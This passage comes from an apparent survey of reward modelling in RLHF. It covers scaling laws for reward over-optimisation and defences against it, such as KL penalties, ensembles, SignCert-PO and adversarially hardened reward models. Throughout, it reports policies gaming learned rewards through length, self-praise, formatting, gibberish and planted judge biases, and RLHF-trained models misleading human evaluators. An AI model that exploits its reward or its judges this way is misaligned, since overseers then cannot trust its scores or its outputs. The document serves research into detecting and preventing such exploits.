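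The incident doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier research on sycophancy as mostly observational, so there too it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

### Too few comparisons

Even with careful raters, a reward model has to generalise from a limited number of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, ten times as much data would add less than 4 points. Doubling the size of the model added about 1.8 points.

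Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so even a perfect model of the group would match an individual's choice between 73% and 84% of the time. The figure would be near 73% if the contractors were unanimous about some pairs of responses and evenly split on the rest, and near 84% if they were divided to the same degree on every pair. Much of the apparent error is therefore disagreement between people, which more data cannot remove.

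### Features that merely go with quality

Longer summaries usually cover more of the original post, so raters tend to prefer them. A reward model trained on their choices cannot easily separate a preference for coverage from a preference for length. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by asking people to improve summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people preferred it (84.1%). When the edits made the summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

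The trained policy wrote longer summaries, but length accounted for only about a third of its advantage over the model that had just imitated human summaries.

More comparisons of the same kind would do little to correct this error, because length would predict approval in the new data too. The reward model needs examples that break this correlation, such as a short summary that raters prefer to a long one.

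### Outputs unlike the training data

Human comparisons barely constrain a reward model's scores for outputs unlike its training data. Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, so raters kept seeing the agent's latest behaviour. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless identical volleys.

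Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to search for nonsense that a reward model would score above GPT-5's answers. The reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of such models, and gave GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts an average score of 17.5. The most successful search produced 800 responses made of repetitive fragments in several languages, with an average score of 43.8. Every one outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. If we read the scores as Bradley–Terry scores, the average gap implies odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

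Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4, so nonsense scores highly only if a search selects it. The search had no KL penalty and could produce text unlike ordinary language, so the result shows how large a top-ranked reward model's errors can be, but not how often ordinary training finds them.

A reward model that helped train one agent may fail to teach another the same behaviour. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained a simulated running robot together with a reward model, froze the reward model, and used it to train a second robot from scratch. They varied how much the first robot practised between rounds of comparisons, but kept the number of comparisons the same. When the first robot practised more, it ran better, but the second robot ran worse.

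This is probably because a well-practised robot supplies almost only clips of good running. The reward model then learns to rank good runs against each other, but it gives poor guidance to a new robot that can't yet run. In another of their tests, an agent earned its true reward by staying in one of two rooms. The first agent rarely left that room, so the data included little from the other room, and some reward models wrongly assigned high rewards there. Several new agents went there to collect these rewards and earned almost no true reward.

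These were small environments with artificial raters, and the effect of extra practice did not appear in the two-room world. Language models are also less exposed to this failure, since they start from a competent reference policy. But developers who reuse a reward model with a different language model face a similar risk, because the new model may write responses that the comparisons never covered.

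### Reward models that write out a judgement

A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgement as text, sometimes after reasoning about the two responses it is comparing. It can draw on what it learned in pretraining, and one might expect the reasoning to make it harder to fool.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this on creative writing. They trained a large judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. On new pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. This judge then labelled the training data for smaller judges and supplied the gold reward. Some of these smaller judges reasoned before answering, while others gave only a verdict. Each smaller judge then trained a policy, which repeatedly wrote two stories and learned to favour the one the judge chose.

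On a fixed set of human-written stories, the judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judge trained the policy with the higher peak gold rating. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than it did after more training, when its accuracy was 82.3%. Accuracy on a fixed test therefore isn't enough to choose a reward model, because the policy soon writes stories unlike those in the test.

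The reasoning and verdict-only judges also differed in how they were trained, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself was the problem. The gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family as the smaller judges, and it may have shared the preferences of the verdict-only ones. When a different model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show a clear preference. Stories also received high gold ratings despite a lack of variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint opened with the same line.

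### Language-model judges with a rubric

Labels from a language model, known as AI feedback, are cheap enough to relieve the shortage of comparisons. An early example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), which used one fixed list of principles for every task. Many developers now give the model that judges responses a separate rubric for each prompt. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the points for those criteria divided by the total available. Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for clear language. A response that meets the first and last criteria earns 7/10, or 0.7.

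A rubric lists the criteria a judge should apply, so the score depends less on a general impression of quality. But the judge can still misapply a criterion, and the rubric may omit something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then checked the results, first with the rubric and then without it.

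| Measure | Weak judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the frontier models before training | 83% medical, 76% science | 92% in both |
| Newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| The same, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality when judged without the rubric, on a 7-point scale | −2.26 medical, −1.65 science | −0.95 medical, −0.31 science |

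The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the mix was nearly the same. About a third occurred when a criterion required two things and the response supplied only one. Others occurred when the judge inferred a claim that the response never made, or accepted a response that was merely on the right topic.

A better judge reduces such errors, but it is expensive to use on every response. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them only occasionally with a stronger model that cost at least 20 times as much. The training judge's scores kept rising after the stronger model's scores had begun to fall. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to generic criteria that appear in many rubrics, such as "well-organized". A policy could satisfy that criterion by opening every answer with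 a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger judge, the frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and under 9% to errors or other faults it should avoid. Listing the facts a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead.

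The comparison is limited because all the assessors were language models and each set-up had only one training run. The frontier models' tastes may also have influenced the result. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language-model judges favour long answers, flattery and answers that vouch for their own quality. AI feedback can therefore preserve some of the weaknesses of human judgement.

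Researchers deliberately planted biases in a judge to see which ones a policy would find. They took an ordinary rubric judge's score and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a set format or praise for itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. In the instruction-following runs, it began to exploit the favoured words at about step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478.

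The order matched how often each feature had accompanied good answers early in training. The favoured words were slightly more common in good answers, while self-praise was more common in bad ones. Ordinary training on quality had probably made the words more frequent before the policy exploited them. If this pattern holds beyond six runs, features like length are especially troublesome, because their correlation with quality both causes the reward model's error and helps the policy find it.

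Self-praise took the longest to find in these runs, but it did the most damage. On a medical benchmark, training without a planted bias raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1.

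## How much optimisation can a learned reward bear?

A flawed reward model can still improve a policy if training stops in time. To find the right moment, researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly during optimisation, which would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of human raters. Most later measurements of over-optimisation follow their design.

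### A gold model in place of the raters

A reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, supplied the gold reward. The experiment then ran as follows:

1. A policy wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the higher score always won. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers kept for testing.
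3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from these comparisons. They were the proxies.
4. The researchers optimised against each proxy and recorded what happened to the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters alone: the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This selection also shifts the distribution of outputs, by

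KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 10 responses gives a KL divergence of 1.4 nats, and picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

### Two laws for the gold reward

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and count the gold reward from the initial policy's average. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their results:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
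- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers that depend on the proxy and the method. This β is unrelated to the weight on a KL penalty. A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means the proxy's errors start to reduce the improvement sooner.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n law.

| d | KL, in nats | Responses to choose from | Gold reward |
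|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2 and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β = 4. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d, so it doesn't show where the gold reward peaks.

With these numbers, losing the whole gain would take 24 million responses to every prompt, so it wouldn't happen by accident. Reinforcement learning has no similar practical limit. In the PPO runs, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew steadily for as long as training continued.

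The reinforcement learning law peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. A policy can change in many ways that affect neither reward but still add to the divergence. A budget of 10 nats may therefore be too large for best-of-n and too small for reinforcement learning. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold peak.

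Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning law can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

Neither formula is derived from theory, but the researchers interpret α as reflecting the effect of selection on noise, which slows the rise of the gold reward without reversing it. They attribute β mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

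### Larger reward models, more comparisons, larger policies

With the policy and the data held constant, larger proxies reached higher peaks in gold reward, and the fitted coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy, and larger proxies did better because their β was smaller. With α fixed, the peak's location depends exponentially on 1/β, so a modest reduction in β moves the peak a long way. With α at 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7 nats to 20 and raises the gold reward there from 1.4 to 1.8.

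More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Collecting new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on each comparison. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different ones reduced it to 0.655. Larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons as smaller ones to do noticeably better than guessing, though the researchers note that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

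A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This was surprising because larger networks found a proxy's flaws sooner in the traffic simulations of Pan and colleagues. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, however. Gao and colleagues also warn that their laws may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

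### A joint limit from data and divergence

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. The joint limit that Aouad and colleagues derived in September 2026, mentioned earlier, supplies one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, it grows roughly like

√(the smaller of log M and K)

In the model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. The reference policy picks among the relevant responses without information about their rewards, while the trained policy can use the comparisons. The proof that no policy can beat the limit has two parts.

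**The divergence budget.** A standard inequality links any two policies. For any quantity f that depends on the chosen response,

average of f under the new policy ≤ KL + log(average of e^f under the old policy)

Let f be t times the amount by which the chosen response's reward exceeds the mean, where t is any positive number. The old policy chooses blindly, so its rewards are normal and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

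gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This bound holds for every t and is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it limits the gain to σ√(2K). If K is 8 nats, for instance, the true reward can rise by at most 4 standard deviations.

**The comparisons.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The policy knows nothing about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Of the responses it does know about, roughly 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even if the comparisons revealed their exact rewards, the policy could do no better than to pick the best one, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. This gives

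gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The argument makes no assumption about how the designer trains the reward model, so a cleverer training method cannot get past it.

A simple procedure comes close to the limit. The designer ranks about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. The policy then draws about e^K of the relevant ones at random and picks the highest-ranked, which is again best-of-n sampling. The result also holds with noisy labels, given enough comparisons.

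The square root of log M is 2.83 for 3,000 comparisons and 3.55 for 300,000, so a hundred times more data raises the gain by only about a quarter, assuming that most responses are relevant to most prompts. If only 1% are, the bound rises by about 45% instead, because the smaller dataset then contains very little information about any one prompt. The extra data also justifies a larger divergence budget, but only by 2.3 to 4.6 nats, depending on whether we use what the simple procedure achieves or the upper bound.

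The law describes the height of the peak but not the descent after it. In the model, the ideal proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimising that proxy too hard stops raising the true reward but does not lower it. Real reward models do worse because they are confidently wrong about some responses.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts they sampled 8,192 responses, then found the number of candidates at which best-of-n selection gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels, these formulas accounted for the following shares of the variation in that peak:

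| Peak gain grows in a straight line with | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

Across all ten settings, the predicted form explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation, even though the gold rewards weren't exactly normally distributed. The fit held up when random noise reversed a third of the labels, and when the researchers reweighted the responses by their proxy scores instead of picking one.

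These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. They distinguish much less clearly between log M and the square root of log M, which rise almost in step over this range. The two fits were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest proxy, though the square root of log M fit better for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. The fitted lines also include a constant, so the measured gain need not rise by exactly a quarter when the data grows a hundredfold. The experiments only involved selecting among responses from a fixed policy. It is still unknown whether the law holds when reinforcement learning changes the policy, or when people supply the comparisons.

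### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, which might seem to leave nothing to over-optimise. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective and solves it for the reward, with β once more the weight on the penalty:

r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant for the prompt

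Any policy therefore implies a reward, which is higher the more likely the policy makes a response relative to the reference policy. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant cancels, and adjusts the policy until its implied rewards agree with the raters' choices. Training needs only a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't require scoring new responses.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall anyway in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with other functions. They used seven values of β and had GPT-4 judge how often their summaries beat human-written ones. This win rate rose and then fell as the policies were allowed to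 move further from the reference.

Runs with a weak constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest, when trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. Adjusting the loss to discourage long summaries did not prevent the decline, so length was not the only feature the policies exploited.

The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, even though the methods involve no reinforcement learning. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The evidence therefore supports a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but it doesn't settle which formula describes the curve.

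Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and one rater prefers A to B while another prefers B to A. If the reference policy treats all three alike, the DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B satisfies this, but so does one that puts nearly all of it on C, which no rater has seen, and splits the rest evenly. A real dataset covers a minute fraction of possible responses, so a great many policies that favour unseen responses can also minimise the loss. In a small artificial environment, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

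The loss is of little use for detecting over-optimisation. For models of a given size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied rewards was clearly related to the win rate.

### How judges that write their verdicts scale

DPO can also learn from fresh responses if something can compare them. Raychev and colleagues did this in creative-writing experiments published in October 2026, using a language model as the judge. They compared judges that reason with judges that give only a verdict, and varied the judge's size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the policy's from 0.6 to 8 billion.

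Quality is measured in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. In one clear case of over-optimisation, a policy that learned from a reasoning judge gained 163 points according to that judge between steps 320 and 460, but lost 301 according to the gold judge. On the gold scale, the policy from step 320 would beat the one from step 460 about 85% of the time.

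Larger judges trained better policies, and the benefit continued after the judge had outgrown the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best verdict-only judge was the largest, at 14 billion. For reasoning judges the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. A formula fitted to all 16 combinations puts numbers on the trend:

| Kind of judge | Gain from doubling the policy's size | Gain from doubling the judge's size |
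|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 176 points | 136 points |
| Reasoning | 119 points | 116 points |

The formula explains 95% of the variation, but it has six adjustable parameters and was fitted to only 16 data points, each from a single training run. It may therefore not predict the results of other experiments.

Policy size mattered here in a way it had not for Gao and colleagues. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best when the recorded training ended, at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. The largest policy peaked highest but began to decline first, as one would expect if it learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses sooner. The two studies differ in almost everything else, including the training method. Gao and colleagues also measured the peak in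 KL divergence, whereas Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, and a larger policy may simply reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

### A gold model is not a person

All these curves depend on the gold measure. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the policy had to answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", which scored 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes as a structural weakness in the road, which scored 0.55. The extra selection improved the answer on the gold scale, but most people would prefer "A sponge".

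A single riddle is weak evidence because scores on individual prompts are noisy, but it illustrates a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment measures how far the proxy departs from its labels, but doesn't test how well those labels match what people want. The proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, so they probably inherited some of its biases. A policy that exploits those biases raises both the proxy and gold scores. If so, human approval would peak earlier than the gold reward does.

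Later researchers have mostly accepted the compromise. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) attributes this to human evaluation being expensive and too slow to provide numerical scores during a training run. Its more realistic test used GPT-4o instead of people. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) justifies its 7-billion-parameter gold model on the ground that it is much larger than the proxies. A larger gold model is harder to imitate, which creates a gap to study, but its size doesn't make its preferences human. Using different model families for the gold model and the proxies at least reduces the risk of shared errors. Aouad and colleagues did this, with a Llama gold model and Qwen proxies, but Raychev and colleagues did not.

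Gold models are also too consistent. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated raters with real ones. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (66%). But its ratings varied less than people's, and experiments that relied on them gave qualitatively different results, especially about over-optimisation. To reproduce the over-optimisation that occurs with human feedback, the researchers built a pool of 13 simulated raters with different models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of the labels at random. A gold model can therefore match people's average judgement and still mislead researchers about how much optimisation a reward learned from people will bear.

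The best evidence that quality rises and then falls as a policy is optimised against a learned reward comes from an experiment with human raters. Stiennon and colleagues optimised several summarising policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Heavier optimisation made them worse even though the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. They also tried best-of-n selection with ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any of their reward models, and at a much lower level.

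People are not a perfect gold measure either, because optimisation can degrade their judgement. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people's error rate when judging programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after RLHF. Someone who tracked only human approval during that training could have missed the peak. A model trained on the correct reward misled people far less often when it was wrong.

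## What slows the over-optimisation of a learned reward?

Developers can slow over-optimisation by constraining the policy, improving the reward model before training so that it is harder to exploit, or correcting the reward during training. Nearly all the evidence about these defences comes from experiments that used a gold reward model or a language-model judge in place of people.

### Penalising drift and stopping early

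A KL penalty is the usual way to limit over-optimisation. A large enough penalty will always prevent it, if only because the policy then learns little. It is less clear whether a penalised policy ends up better than one trained without a penalty and stopped at the right time.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point did not slow over-optimisation. Whatever the penalty's weight, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as early stopping would. It also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so they left it out of their other runs.

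*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for a language-model judge. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason before scoring. They tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1, and none measurably improved on training without a penalty, according to a stronger judge.

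*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty narrows the policy's search but leaves the flawed score unchanged.

Early stopping is hard to time because the proxy score doesn't show when true performance peaks, so developers need a more trusted measure to decide when to stop. They need the same kind of measurement to choose a penalty weight, though a weight that worked in one run may also work in the next.

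The choice of reference policy matters too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of loosening the penalty in stages. One keeps the original reference policy and divides β, the weight on the penalty, by 2, then by 3, and so on. The other keeps β constant but makes the current policy the new reference at the start of each stage. In theory the two are equivalent. If every stage reaches its optimum, each reset multiplies a response's probability by another factor of exp(r(y)/β), so after i stages it is proportional to

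π₀(y) × exp(i × r(y)/β)

This is also the optimum for the original reference policy with a penalty of β/i. In practice, resets worked better than weakening the penalty, which the researchers attribute to a reset keeping the policy near the good region found in the previous stage, whereas a weaker penalty lets it drift away. Training for longer between resets also gave more gold reward for a given KL divergence. A penalty can therefore improve the trade-off in some set-ups, although the fixed penalty used by Gao and colleagues did not.

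### Discounting doubtful updates

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective restraint, SignCert-PO. If an error in the reward model flips the sign of a response's advantage, training reinforces a bad response or suppresses a good one.

A typical reward model ends with a layer that computes the score as a weighted sum of features. SignCert-PO measures how much those weights would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage:

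Δ = |A| ÷ ‖h − h̄‖

Here A is the advantage, h is the response's list of features, and h̄ is the average of these lists over its group. A change of size τ in the weights can alter the advantage by at most τ × ‖h − h̄‖, so the advantage keeps its sign as long as τ is below Δ. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against.

Suppose two responses lie at a distance of 2 from the group's average features and have advantages of 0.5 and 0.1. Their values of Δ are 0.25 and 0.05. If ε is 0.1, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. The first response still becomes more probable, but less strongly. The second becomes less probable, even though the reward model scored it above average. These reversals are common because the method sets ε so that a chosen share of the Δ values in each batch, 40% in one set of runs, falls below it.

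Ono and colleagues measured how often a gold model preferred the policy's outputs to reference responses.

| Policy and task | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training (Dr. GRPO) | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
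| Qwen2.5 1.5B, general instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, general instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

For the smallest policy, the ordinary run's gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100, but even that peak was below SignCert-PO's final gold reward, so stopping the ordinary run early would not have matched SignCert-PO. The method added almost nothing to the training time. It still needed the KL penalty, because the gold reward collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very small. Ono and colleagues used the gold model to choose the settings for every method, which developers without a gold model could not do.

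SignCert-PO can detect only errors that a small change in the reward model would reverse. If the reward model strongly and consistently favours long answers, a padded answer has a large advantage and a large Δ, and training reinforces it almost as usual.

### Several reward models at once

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. If their errors differ, a response that exploits one model should score poorly with the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are pessimistic, because disagreement between the models lowers the reward.

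Suppose five reward models score two answers, one of which exploits a flaw in the fifth model.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits the fifth model | 2, 2, 1, 2, 8 | 3.0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Good answer | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.3 |

The mean favours the exploit, while both pessimistic rules favour the good answer.

Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 responses, neither pessimistic rule led to over-optimisation. The final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Simply averaging the models' scores did lead to over-optimisation with noisy labels.

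Coste and colleagues found that, under reinforcement learning, pessimistic scoring reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion, using comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and trained five reward models from each, using a different random seed every time. The 25 reward models at each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, on both summaries and dialogue.

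Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same outputs. Ensembles with separately pretrained members therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, though both worked better than single models. Coste and colleagues had used the second kind, which takes less compute to train.

Even the more varied ensembles missed some exploits. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused stock answer formats. The members of each ensemble shared these preferences because they had all learned from the same data. If each of five reward models adds a point for length, the mean rises by a point and the variance does not change. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, independent errors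 average out, but the resulting policy converges to the one that is best for the members' shared, biased reward.

An ensemble of weak reward models can also do harm. Ono and colleagues combined three smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable with that of a single large one. Their smallest policy's win rate fell from 15.7% before training to 6.1% after.

Disagreement is also a poor predictor of the quality of ordinary responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the gold score and the disagreement of two reward models on responses from the starting policy. The correlation was −0.70 on responses written to provoke disagreement. They concluded that disagreement is more useful for finding a reward model's mistakes than as a penalty during training.

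### Training a reward model on outputs that fool it

Their method, Adv-RM, works as follows:

1. The researchers take the reward model they want to harden and a second one for comparison.
2. They use reinforcement learning to train an attacking policy. It earns reward for responses that the first model scores above the starting policy's average and the second scores as low as possible.
3. They keep the responses with unusually large disagreement and pair each with an above-average response from the starting policy. They label the ordinary response as better, without asking a person.
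4. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.

Before hardening, the attack worked on three leading reward models, one with 340 billion parameters. Human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks on them. One model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. After two rounds of hardening, the attack no longer worked.

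An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a hardened reward model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as one trained with a conventional reward model. Its peak quality was only slightly higher in the tests with a gold model, and the whole procedure took three times as much computing power. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

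The attacks may also differ from what ordinary training exploits. When Bukharin and colleagues deliberately over-trained a policy, it often still wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. If both reward models give high scores to heavy formatting, the attacking policy isn't rewarded for exposing this flaw.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied whether protection against one attack carries over to others. They tested reward models and two kinds of search-engine model, all of which score texts. Most of the attacks on reward models edited a rejected response step by step until it outscored the preferred one. Training on a mixture of attacks cut the success rate of simple character and word edits from 93.3% to 62.7%. But plausible word substitutions suggested by a language model still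 succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%, although they needed about 83 steps instead of 49.

Across the three kinds of model, training against word swaps often gave little protection against inserted sentences, and vice versa. Hardening the reward had a modest effect on the trained policy. With the weaker of two KL penalties, a language-model judge preferred the policy trained on the hardened reward in about 46% of comparisons and the other policy in about 43%. The policy trained on the hardened reward also drifted less from the reference policy. Tamber and colleagues stress that no method made any of the models fully robust.

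A hardened reward model is still a learned reward rather than an adversarial one, because developers freeze it before they train the final policy, whereas a discriminator keeps learning from the policy it rewards. A discriminator's labels also mark where each sample came from, while in Adv-RM both responses in an adversarial pair come from language models and the label marks which one is probably worse.

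### Fresh comparisons in each round

Developers can also pause training, collect comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and train a new reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four such rounds on a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps against the new reward model.

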